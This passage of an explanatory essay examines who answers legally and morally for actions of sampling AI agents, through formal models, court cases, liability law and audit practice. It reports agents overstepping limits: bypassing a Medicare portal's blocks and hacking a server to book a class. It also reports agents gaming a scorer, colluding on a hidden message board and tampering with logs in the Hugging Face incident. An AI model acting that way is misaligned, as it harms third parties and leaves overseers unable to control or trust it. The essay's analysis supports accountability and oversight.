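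An operator who knew the odds clearly meets the condition. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness is the largest reduction in the chance of harm that some alternative would have brought, discounted if that alternative was burdensome. Withholding permission to delete backups would have reduced the chance from 14.9 percent to zero, so the operator's degree is 0.149 if withholding it imposed no burden.

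The designer's degree of blameworthiness depends on how the designer expected operators to use the system. If the designer expected half of them to draw once and half to draw sixteen times, a rule that refuses to delete backups would have reduced the average chance of deletion from 7.9 percent to zero. Ignorance doesn't necessarily reduce blameworthiness. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge a doctor who didn't read the warnings about a drug by the probabilities those warnings would have given, and we could similarly judge an operator who never tested the generator by what the tests would have shown.

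### Responsibility in planning

*Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2023) defines three kinds of responsibility for an avoidable outcome. Someone is actively responsible if their own actions guaranteed the outcome, whatever anyone else did. They are passively responsible if they could have prevented it, given what the others actually did. They are contributively responsible if they belonged to a group whose actions guaranteed it, and the group's actions would not have guaranteed it without theirs. For example, if three people push a car off a cliff when two would have been enough, each of the three is contributively responsible.

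If we treat the seed as part of the starting situation, neither the designer nor the operator is actively responsible for the deletion, but both are passively responsible, because each could have prevented it whatever the other did. Their choices together guaranteed the deletion, so both are also contributively responsible.

Parker and colleagues prove that somebody is always contributively responsible for an outcome that happened but wasn't inevitable. They leave moral responsibility undefined and their model has no probabilities, so the result doesn't prove that responsibility gaps can't exist. They also assume that everyone knows what everyone can do, and they treat every possible outcome as foreseen. The designer who had never heard of this company's backups knew much less than they assume.

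Other researchers have added probabilities. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines degrees of responsibility for agents whose actions have uncertain results. It also considers agents that weigh expected rewards against the responsibility they may incur. In *A mathematical theory of responsibility in decision-making of robots and artificial agents*, Carcaterra (2026) bases responsibility on probability and formulates it using the mathematics of controlling systems that change partly at random.

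An agent can also use such definitions before it acts. Parker and colleagues prove that if every agent avoids plans that might make it passively responsible for a bad outcome, that outcome won't happen unless it was inevitable. The designer could have the cloud-bill agent remove any candidate that might make it responsible for lost data and rank the rest by savings. However, Parker and colleagues assume that an agent can always do nothing, so the designer would have to let the cloud-bill agent decline to act when no candidate is left.

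## How courts and legislatures assign the acts of automated systems

A court that has to decide who answers for the lost backups can't wait for computer scientists to agree on a definition of intention. It uses the states of mind that the law already recognises. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a pattern for state criminal laws, lists four. Each of them fits a different operator of the cloud-bill agent:

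| State of mind | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The person wants the result | The operator searches for a seed that leads to deletion |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | The operator knows the odds and sets n to 1,000 |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | The operator knows the odds and sets n to 16 |
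| Negligence | The person should have been aware of such a risk | The operator never tests the generator |

An operator who knows the odds can move from recklessness to knowledge just by raising n, without wanting the deletion any more than before. It is less clear that repeated runs amount to knowledge. If the agent runs with 16 draws every night for a month, the chance of at least one deletion is about 99 percent, although it is under 15 percent on any single night. A company that builds hundreds of skyscrapers can be practically certain that a worker will die on one of its sites, but we wouldn't normally say that it knowingly killed him.

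If the system has no mind, it has none of these states, so courts must either find a person behind the system who had the required one or apply a rule that doesn't require any. The fullest attempt by a court to find such a person came in a dispute over cryptocurrency.

### Quoine v B2C2

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. Its own software made about 98 percent of the market-making trades, which keep a market supplied with offers to buy and sell. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update this software to match, and the software stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. By 19 April, few orders were left. The exchange's system calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether no longer had enough collateral, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer.

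The best offers left came from B2C2, a trading firm. One of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed its software to fall back on a price of 10 bitcoins per ether whenever the exchange listed too few orders to work from. That was about 250 times the market rate of about 0.04 bitcoins. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoins, for 3,092 bitcoins. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

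Quoine argued that the trades were void for unilateral mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a term and the other knew it. If the other party merely ought to have known, a court can set the contract aside only if that party also behaved unconscionably. But nobody at B2C2 knew the trades were happening, so Quoine wanted the court to imagine what the parties would have known if they had met on the floor of an exchange. The trial judge rejected this as artificial, because both sides had chosen to trade without people. He compared the software to a kitchen blender, where the relevant knowledge is held by the person who puts the ingredients in and starts it. For trading software, he looked instead to the knowledge of the programmer, who made it work as it does.

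In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), four of the five judges in the Singapore Court of Appeal accepted the trial judge's approach of looking at the programmer's knowledge. They reasoned that B2C2's software was deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, so it could only do what its programmer had set it to do. The trial judge had asked what the programmer, Boonen, knew when he wrote the relevant part of the program. The majority also considered what he knew after that, up to the moment of each contract. Otherwise, a programmer or operator could discover a mistake, leave the program running to profit from it, and argue that they hadn't known about the mistake when the program was written.

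The majority then asked whether Boonen knew, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of such mistakes. They found that he wasn't. He had started with a much higher price and lowered it twice. He chose the final price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and he thought trades at that price were unlikely. He had never considered customers whose positions might be closed automatically. The majority also held that the customers had made no mistake about a term of the contract, because their mistake was to assume that the exchange would work. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract, but the court rejected its claim that Quoine had held the bitcoins on trust.

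The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have let Quoine undo the trades. The morning after the trades, Boonen had emailed Quoine about a "major Quoine database breakdown". Mance thought the court should ask what someone in Boonen's position would have believed if he had known the actual circumstances, and he found the answer in the email. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote. Reversing the trades would have taken a windfall from B2C2 without harming anyone who had since bought the bitcoins.

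### A fixed rule with random options

The majority used "deterministic" to mean both that the behaviour of B2C2's software was repeatable and that Boonen had decided what it would do. Only the first is true of the cloud-bill agent. Anyone with the seed and an exact copy of the system can repeat a run, but no programmer wrote plan C.

Tan (2022), in *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, argues that the case leaves a gap for contracts made by non-deterministic AI, by which he means neural networks that keep adjusting themselves after deployment. He excludes networks whose training has stopped, because in theory they give the same output for the same input. The cloud-bill agent's frozen generator therefore falls outside this gap, even though sampling makes its plans vary from draw to draw. But it doesn't fit his account of deterministic programs either,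 because he traces each step of such a program to a programmer's decision. The London law firm Kingsley Napley (2019) came closer to the difficulty in its comment on the trial judgment. It thought the case might have been much harder if Boonen had not fixed the software's price limits in advance.

The majority's test therefore works better for the scoring rule than for the generator. The designer of the savings formula can testify about what they knew and wanted when they wrote it. The randomness of the draws is less of an obstacle because the majority expected programmers to foresee only the type of mistake, not the exact one. A court could ask whether the designer realised that a destructive plan might win, without asking whether they foresaw plan C on the eleventh draw. No one is in Boonen's position for the generator, because the engineers who trained it didn't choose its plans one by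 one and knew nothing about this company's backups.

Suppose the storage provider's website offers a year of storage for $10 because someone left three zeros off the price. One of the sixteen candidates is to buy at that price, and the savings rule ranks it first. On the majority's main formulation, the provider probably could not escape the contract on the ground of mistake, because sellers also offer genuine discounts and the designer had no reason to think that only mistaken sellers would accept the agent's orders. But a rule that considers only savings will tend to select pricing errors, because they produce the largest savings, and drawing more candidates makes it likelier that one is on the list. The majority also said that a programmer who designs an algorithm to exploit such mistakes has the necessary knowledge, even if the mistake comes later. A designer who counted on pricing errors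 would have that knowledge, no matter how unpredictable the draws were.

The result is stranger if the generator writes "this price is obviously a typing error" in the winning plan. Under the majority's approach, that sentence matters only if a person read it in time, because only people's knowledge counts. Mance would ask what a reasonable buyer would have thought on seeing the price, so it would not matter whether a person, a formula or a random draw had produced the order. His test is therefore easier to apply to a sample-and-select agent, but it makes automated contracts less certain, because a court may reopen a trade after both programs have worked as designed.

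### Authorising a range of acts

One could try to avoid the question of knowledge by saying that anyone who deploys a sampler authorises everything it might draw. On this view, the operator authorised resizing machines, moving data and deleting backups, and chance only settled which happened. The majority in *Quoine* gave this argument some support. It described the traders as content to accept what their algorithms did, at least within the programmed parameters, and relied on an English case in which insurers had to honour policies that their software had issued without their knowledge.

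The insurers had agreed on the criteria for issuing policies, so they knew what kind of contract the software could make. The operator of the cloud-bill agent has agreed to something much vaguer. That agreement could cover every action the agent's permissions allow, every action that might lower the bill, or only the kinds of plan that a reasonable number of test runs would reveal. Plan C falls within all three if the tester draws a few hundred plans. A plan to break into the storage provider's billing system and change the invoice might fall only within the second, and it would be absurd to infer from the goal that the operator had authorised it.

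*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), considers who should bear the loss when agents depart from their instructions or act unexpectedly despite safeguards. It deals with civil liability and makes no policy recommendations, according to *IMDA issues discussion paper on legal responsibility for AI agents* (2026), by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners. *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, written for The Business Times by the chief technology officer of Singapore's government technology agency, retells one of the paper's examples. A user tells her assistant agent to sign her up for a class at midnight. The server holding her data is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into it and leaks other people's personal information. Its reasoning trail shows that it would normally have checked with her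 first, but it decided that she was asleep and the class might fill up.

Signing up for the class was the user's goal, and the hack was a means to it, but she didn't authorise hacking in any ordinary sense. Randomness adds little to this case. If the agent would hack the server in one run out of fifty, the user has accepted that risk only if she knew about it or should have. The claim that she authorised a range of acts therefore brings back the question of what she could foresee, which it was supposed to avoid. (Yao's three types of interaction are another attempt to decide which means a person has delegated.)

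The argument is stronger for contracts, where the other side needs to know whose order it has received. The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* from UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, takes this approach. The General Assembly endorsed it in December 2024. Under Article 7, the parties to a contract can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and that person can't deny it solely because the outcome was unexpected. So if the storage provider carries out a deletion command from the cloud-bill agent, the operator can't disown the command just because plan C came up only once in sixteen draws. Article 7 leaves the legal consequences to other rules, so attribution doesn't imply that the operator intended the deletion or must compensate the customers.

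Under Article 8, roughly, the other party can't rely on an action if the person to whom it is attributed could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known this. In the $10 storage order, the sale would still be the provider's act under Article 7, but Article 8 might prevent the buyer from enforcing it. If no person at the buyer's company saw the price, a court would still have to decide whose knowledge counts and when, as in *Quoine*. A model law binds nobody until a country enacts it, though businesses can use its rules in their contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms that take account of the model law. The European Law Institute had not adopted these terms when the draft was circulated in May.

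### Copyright and choosing among outputs

Copyright lawyers have argued about whether choosing among a machine's outputs makes someone an author. In a January 2025 report on whether AI outputs can have copyright, the US Copyright Office concluded that, with the systems then available, prompts alone don't give a user enough control to be the author of the output. It compared resubmitting a revised prompt to re-rolling dice, because the user gets more outputs to choose from but no more control over how the system makes them. Some people had pointed out that Jackson Pollock didn't control exactly where his paint landed. The Office replied that he chose the colours, layers and texture, and carried out these choices with his own body. A person can still have copyright in a creative arrangement of several outputs, or in their own changes to one.

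The best-known test of this position is *Allen v. Perlmutter*. Jason Allen used at least 624 prompts in the image generator Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. The Copyright Office's Review Board refused to register the image in September 2023 because Allen would not give up his claim to the parts that Midjourney had generated. He sued in federal court in Colorado in 2024. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court held in March 2025 that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted. Stephen Thaler had named his machine as the only author, so the court did not have to decide how much a person in Allen's position must contribute.

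Allen looked at the images and adjusted his prompts in response, whereas the cloud-bill operator saw none of the sixteen plans. If Allen isn't the author of his picture, the operator is certainly not the author of plan C's text. The operator may still be the author of the deletion. A newspaper editor who picks a libellous cartoon from a pile of submissions didn't draw it and has no copyright in it, but did decide to print it. Choosing an output is only weak evidence that someone created it, but much better evidence that they decided how it would be used. The Copyright Office's view is therefore a reason not to treat a scoring rule as the author of a plan, but the person or organisation whose standard the rule expresses could still be the author of the act of carrying it out.

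### Rules that do not require a guilty mind

Legislatures can also avoid the search for a state of mind. California did so in a small way with Assembly Bill No. 316 (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada had tried a similar argument in Canada when its chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking. According to The Business Times, the airline tried to treat the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for what it told customers. The tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay.

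The California rule covers both the designer and the operator of the cloud-bill agent, but it doesn't make either liable. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", and defendants can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability. The designer could argue that the operator's extra draws caused the deletion, or that nobody could have foreseen it. If either defendant blamed the random draw, a court would probably reject that as the forbidden defence in other words. But the defendant could still present evidence that the generator proposes deletion only once in a million draws, because that would bear on foreseeability.

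The European Union's new Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and it applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer must pay for the kinds of harm the directive covers if a defective product causes them, even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider, among other things, the product's ability to keep learning after release. The injured person must normally prove the defect and the causal link. A court can presume either one if the product's technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

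Compensation for the lost backups depends largely on whose data they contained. Under the Directive, only individuals can receive compensation, and destroyed data is covered only if nobody used it for professional purposes. The company could not claim for its customer records, but a customer whose family photographs were in the backups might. The manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless the country has removed this defence. The defence would be weak for the designer of the cloud-bill agent, who could probably have found plan C with a few hundred test draws.

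In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin give a general argument for such rules. They point out that many laws make liability depend on intention, so people could avoid liability by using an AI program that has none. They propose objective standards, already common in law, which judge conduct by what a reasonable person would have known or done. A court could presume that an actor intended the foreseeable results of its actions, require reasonable care, or impose strict liability. In every case, the people and companies that design, deploy and use the program would bear the consequences. In libel, for example, they compare a program that produces false statements to a badly designed product rather than a reckless journalist.

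Ayres and Balkin's approach makes the cloud-bill case easy because nobody has to decide whether the agent meant to delete the backups. The operator could have withheld the permission with almost no effort, and the designer could have written a rule that blocks such plans, so a court could find both careless.

Ayres and Balkin's presumption of intention is harder to accept in criminal law. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court overturned a murder conviction because the judge had told the jury that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts. When a crime requires intention, the prosecution has to prove it. If a court presumed that the operator intended to delete the backups because the deletion was foreseeable, it would treat a careless person as a deliberate wrongdoer. Ayres and Balkin could reply that a court can impose a duty of reasonable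 care without treating carelessness as intention, and that their main examples are civil. This reply answers the objection in cases about compensation, but leaves open what to do about crimes that require intention.

A duty of care has a different weakness, because it doesn't help people whom an agent harms after everyone has taken reasonable precautions. Strict liability would compensate them, but The Business Times warns that it would remove the incentive to test, since a company that tests thoroughly would pay the same as one that releases a half-finished agent. This seems mistaken if testing works, because the careful company would pay the same for each accident but have fewer accidents. Foreseeability is still a problem under a duty of care. As the newspaper points out, a bank that uses a trading agent can foresee losses, even if it can't foresee the exact fault, but it is much harder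 to foresee that an agent told to book a class will attack a server. Chesterman (2026), in *They can book trips and manage work projects*, similarly thinks that the law can deal with many of agents' mistakes, and that the harder questions arise when delegation turns into loss of control.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal had blocked the agent's access to some information and that the agent found a way around the blocks. OpenAI said that the agent had obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that there was no evidence of access to patient records. The case is relevant here for who answered for the agent's actions.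 It can't serve as an example of sampling and selection because the published accounts don't describe how the agent chose its steps.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, opened his evidence to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October with an apology. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, had declined to appear. OpenAI had learnt of the access in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly listed address. Kwon said that the company should have handled its responsibilities better, and he called the breach accidental. A spokesperson had earlier told Information Age that the models "took actions we did not intend". OpenAI thus accepted that it had to answer for the breach but denied intending it.

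Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). A charge would be difficult under existing law because the basic offence of unauthorised access in Australia's Criminal Code requires a person who intends the access and knows it is unauthorised. OpenAI says its staff didn't know about the access until two months later. The agent had encountered the portal's refusals, but it isn't a person. The news aggregator HeadTopics reports, in *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

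On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it ordered after the breach. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that AI companies will have to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, and that a new regulator will be able to impose significant penalties. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. It will also consider a "failure to prevent" offence (Bot Mutiny, *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026). Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said that nobody should be able to claim they did not know the computer was loaded.

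Australia already has an offence of this type for foreign bribery. A company commits it if an employee or other associate bribes a foreign official for the company's benefit, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the company's managers knew about the bribe, but they do have to prove that somebody committed bribery, which requires a guilty mind. An AI agent can't supply the guilty mind, so an offence modelled on this one would have to define the conduct that companies must prevent in terms of what the system does, such as getting past an access control, rather than what anyone intended. If parliament did this, the operator of a sample-and-select agent could not escape conviction by showing that the plan was an unlucky draw. It would have to show that it had taken adequate steps to keep such plans from being carried out.

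## Oversight and auditing: what to record, rerun and test

An operator can't prove that it took adequate steps with a log entry showing only that the agent deleted a storage volume at 2.14 a.m. The entry leaves out the plans that the agent passed over and the reason this one won. To attribute the deletion to the generator, the rule or a person, an auditor needs most of these records:

| Record | Question it helps to answer |
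|---|---|
| All the candidates, including the rejected ones | Was a safer plan available? |
| The score of every candidate | Did the agent carry out the plan that the rule ranked first, and how narrowly did it win? |
| The version of the scoring rule, and who approved it | Whose standard selected the plan? |
| The number of draws, n, and who set it | Who made an unlikely plan more likely, and by how much? |
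| The seed, and who or what set it | Did the plan come up by chance, or did someone look for a seed that led to it? |
| The model version and sampling settings | Which generator proposed the plan, and can anyone still test it? |
| The full input, including instructions, files and tool results | Did someone ask for this plan, and what did the generator know about the backups? |
| The agent's permissions and any human approval | Who could have blocked the plan, and what did the approver see? |

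Suppose the list contains thirteen copies of plan A, two of plan B and one of plan C. The generator supplied fifteen safe plans, but the rule selected plan C, so the rule failed. If all sixteen candidates would have destroyed data, no ranking could have saved the backups, and the auditor should examine the generator, its input and the agent's inability to decline. A log that records only the selected plan would be the same in both cases.

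The input matters because incomplete instructions can make an act look like disobedience. In a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet. The prompt named the networks they could attack, but OpenAI, whose model was among those involved, reports that nobody had told the agents what they were allowed to do with their internet access. The institute considers this a possible contributing cause.

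For *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions*, Barbieri, Vargas and Ferraz (2026) stored each model's prompt, raw response, parsed response and reason for stopping, among other things. A limit of 500 tokens had cut off one model's answers, and an auditor with only the parsed responses would have mistaken them for decisions to recommend nothing.

Even a complete log may not be genuine. In *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) kept a journal of a simulated world with several scripted agents and rebuilt the world's state from it without calling a language model. The rebuilt state matched all 156 checkpoints. Their checks caught all 1,332 deliberately corrupted journals, but only because they had kept the original closing record separately. Without that record, all 144 journals with the end cut off passed. An operator could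 remove everything from the deletion onwards and still have a consistent log. Giving each closing record to an outside party would prevent this.

The seed has a similar weakness, since an auditor can't tell from a log how many other seeds the operator tried beforehand on a copy of the system. The operator could rule this out by submitting the goal before a public lottery draw and using the result as the seed.

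### What a rerun needs

With good records, an auditor can try to run the agent again, but restoring the seed controls only one source of variation. Hydari and Iqbal distinguish six layers at which an agent's behaviour can vary. For the cloud-bill agent, they look like this:

| Layer | What can change | What a faithful rerun needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The tokens drawn for each plan | The same model, input, settings and random-number state |
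| Serving | The token probabilities themselves | The same model version, numerical routines and grouping of requests |
| Context | The text that reaches the model | Saved copies of retrieved files, memory, policies and the list of tools |
| Parsing | How software turns the model's text into commands or retries | The same parser, validation rules and timing |
| Tools | What the storage service reports back | Recorded responses or a snapshot of the service |
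| Workflow | The effect on the business, such as lost customer records | No seed controls this, so someone has to trace and measure the whole process |

Customers of a hosted model usually can't control the serving layer. The provider processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round their results, a different order can give a slightly different sum. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one ranks higher, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ. This can happen even at temperature zero, when the software makes no random draw.

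A savings formula gives plan C the same score every time, but a language model used as a scorer may not, even at temperature zero. It might score plan C at 81 and plan B at 80 on the night of the deletion, then reverse the two the next morning. An auditor who had only the morning's scores would wrongly conclude that the agent had ignored its own ranking. The auditor needs the original scores and should also have the model score the same list many times. If the winner keeps changing, chance affected the selection as well as the options, which weakens the case that the deletion reflected a settled standard.

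An inexact rerun can still be useful. Hydari and Iqbal recommend fixed seeds as a diagnostic tool, because someone who holds everything else constant can test whether a new prompt or parser changed the result.

### How many runs

If the auditor restores the seed and every other condition, the agent deletes the backups again, however rare deletion is. With a new seed, it keeps them about 85 percent of the time, so someone who reruns it once will probably decide that the deletion was a fluke. The agent's disposition to delete backups is a rate, so measuring it takes many runs with different seeds.

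Even a long test can miss plan C, which the generator proposes once in a hundred draws. The chance that 300 independent draws all miss it is 0.99^300, or 4.9 percent, so about one tester in twenty would see no deletion. In general, N draws without a deletion rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only probabilities above about 3/N, which is 1 percent for 300 draws.

If the agent draws sixteen plans, a limit of 1 percent per draw still allows a 14.9 percent chance of deletion per run. To show that the risk per run is below 1 percent, the tester has to show that the risk per draw is below about 0.063 percent. That takes roughly 4,770 draws without a deletion, or about 300 full runs.

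A tester learns more from the sampled options than from only the plans the agent carries out. If the rule ranks deletion last, thousands of full runs may pass without a deletion, even though the generator proposes it as often as ever. A designer who had seen only the executed plans would have no warning that changing the rule could lead to deletions.

The records should also include failed and abandoned tests. A test of fifty single draws misses plan C about 60 percent of the time. A tester who repeats the test after each failure, up to three attempts in all, will therefore get a clean result about 94 percent of the time and could report only that one.

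In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A single run of each model could not have established this difference in rates.

A rate can mislead if it combines different systems. In the test with live internet access, UK AISI ran one challenge 122 times across several models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, or 8 percent of runs. But 17 of those actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol, so the 8 percent doesn't describe either model. A rate may also not hold in a new setting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Even 4,770 clean draws with one prompt may reveal little about what the generator would propose with another.

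### Rescoring the stored candidates

An auditor who has the candidates can also change the rule and see which plan would have won. Suppose the predicted monthly savings are again $2,000 for plan A, $5,000 for plan B and $9,000 for plan C. Plan C deletes the backups, so if the rule subtracts more than $4,000 for destroying data, plan B wins and the backups survive. If the company would have paid ten times that to keep them, the savings rule was a very poor match for its priorities. The auditor can do this without calling the generator, and can repeat it for every stored run before anyone adopts the new rule.

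Qu, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Propose, Don't Judge*, did something similar with investment factors. A factor ranks stocks by some characteristic, such as recent price rises, to try to predict returns. The study compared three proposers of factors: a simple script, an algorithm that favours whatever has worked recently, and a language model. A fixed referee that the proposers couldn't alter admitted factors based only on market results from after each proposal.

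The referee gives every factor one unit of imaginary capital and bets part of it each day that the ranking is right. A worthless factor's capital is not expected to grow, so its chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5 percent. Because the study allowed for 2,000 candidates, the referee required 2,000/0.05, or 40,000 units, for the first admission. The guarantee holds no matter when someone checks the result, so a proposer gains nothing by stopping at a lucky moment, whereas a tester who repeats a fifty-draw test can.

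In simulated campaigns on ten years of Chinese share prices, the fixed referee admitted an average of 11.7 below-target factors per campaign, whether the script or one of the language models proposed them. Three looser referees, modelled on common practice, admitted 86 to 196 with the script and 37 to 78 with that language model. Qu and colleagues' counting method somewhat favoured the fixed referee. When they judged each factor only on the days after its admission, the fixed referee's advantage with the script fell from 7–17 times to 5–11 times.

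They had recorded all 540 runs, so they could later change how the simulated portfolios traded and recompute the results from the logs. All 220 runs that used a language model reproduced the referee's original results exactly.

Qu and colleagues also rescored the stored proposals with a different referee, an ordinary statistical test after 500 trading days. With the script as proposer, this referee admitted 16.4 substandard factors on a small set of factor families, compared with 11.7 for the original referee. On a larger set, the figures were 41.4 and 9.8. They point out that this isn't the same as a new campaign, because the proposals were made under the original referee. The same problem arises if the cloud-bill agent acts in several steps. If plan B had won at the first step, the agent would have seen different files afterwards and drawn different plans. Rescoring is therefore reliable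 only up to the first step at which the winner changes.

### Fixed rules that are consistently wrong

The referee of Qu and colleagues also shows how a rule can work as designed and still choose badly. It tested whether a factor predicted the next day's returns. Momentum, which bets that rising shares will keep rising, predicted almost nothing over one day in this market but did better over several weeks. In one comparison, the referee's portfolio held six momentum factors, while a portfolio that admitted every factor held 892. The portfolio without a referee had the better risk-adjusted return in every starting year, partly because it held more momentum factors and partly because the referee took about 500 trading days to admit a good factor.

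Atkinson (2026), in *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI*, reports a starker failure. His system advises universities on when to contact struggling students. A small trained model reads twelve numbers about a student and selects one of five actions, including no action, and a language model only writes the explanation. The same numbers always lead to the same action. By contrast, when Atkinson asked systems based on GPT-4o about each of 800 students ten times, they sometimes changed their answers. (His tables disagree about how often, with 2.1 to 11 percent in one and 0.2 to 2.9 percent in another.)

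In the original run, the deterministic model chose the correct action for only 8.6 percent of students two weeks into the course, because the software had exported an untrained version of it. Recommending no action for everyone would have scored 91.8 percent. Rerunning the test would not have revealed the error, because the model would have given the same wrong answers every time. After the correction, the model scored 99.8 percent on a different group of students. These scores measure agreement with a rule that Atkinson wrote himself, so even 99.8 percent doesn't show that the advice helps students.

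*Separating Diagnosis from Control* (Zhong, Su and Witbrock, 2026) describes a simulated care home where a language model assessed lonely residents every seven days, and fixed formulas then adjusted the provision of social events and home visits. After 200 days, average loneliness among the 30 residents was 0.607 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.687 when the language model set the provision itself, 0.674 when provision was fixed at a moderate level, and 0.717 with no provision.

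Zhong and colleagues attribute the result to the explicit rules, which are easier to audit. But in all four test runs, the formulas increased home visits until they reached the maximum, and the study did not test giving the maximum from the first day. The formulas could also change the provision only in small steps, while the language model could make large jumps. The result may therefore depend more on the number of visits and the size of the steps than on whether the formulas or the language model decided.

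An agent can usually make the same choice as a trusted rule and still act wrongly, so checking how often they agree isn't enough. Barbieri and colleagues built an artificial adviser that agreed with their reference portfolio 94 percent of the time on average, but gave valid orders in only 58 percent of runs. It picked the right shares but split the orders in ways that incurred extra fees. In their tests on 24 difficult scenarios, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gave valid orders in 60 and 53 percent of runs, respectively. These figures rose to 100 and 99 percent when ordinary code did the fee arithmetic. A fixed rule is clearly useful for a calculation with a known right answer, but using one to decide whether to give up backups to save money doesn't make the decision right.

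### Inferring motives from records

An auditor can see from a savings formula's scores why plan C won, but when agents have no written rule, the auditor has to infer their aims from what they did and what they wrote while doing it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

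noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board, and that 700 joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the attack mainly served to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours and then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. This fits the investigators' conclusion, since agents that could already cheat had less use for stolen answers than for knowledge of the scorer.

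The 1,200 agents read one another's messages, so the 700 that joined can't be treated like 700 deletions in 1,200 independent runs. The share that joined is therefore not a disposition in the sense used in the test-run arithmetic.

The written record was also unreliable in places. The agents tried to tamper with logs, and noze reports that 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. Even a genuine transcript may contain reasons that had no effect on what the agent did, like the remark about a lawsuit in plan C. With a sample-and-select agent, the auditor can delete the remark and use the selection rule to score the plan again. The investigators had no such rule to apply to the Hugging Face agents, so they had to look for patterns across many transcripts, using AI systems to help them read. In a post archived by The Code, one person involved in the work thought they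 had understood the agents' reasoning fairly well in aggregate, but expected such investigations to get harder.

Investigators who know what the agents were trying to do may still not know where that aim came from. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. If they did, the standard the agents acted on came partly from whoever designed the rewards, just as the savings standard came from whoever wrote the formula. To find out, investigators need access to the training records, which only the developer can give. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions beyond what its report notes. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, still found the terms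 of access far too restrictive and argued that the law should compel companies to allow investigations of serious incidents.

### Approving a rule and approving an act

Under Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, systems classed as high-risk must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and deployers, who roughly correspond to designers and operators, must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can interpret their output, guard against trusting them too readily, override them and stop them. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

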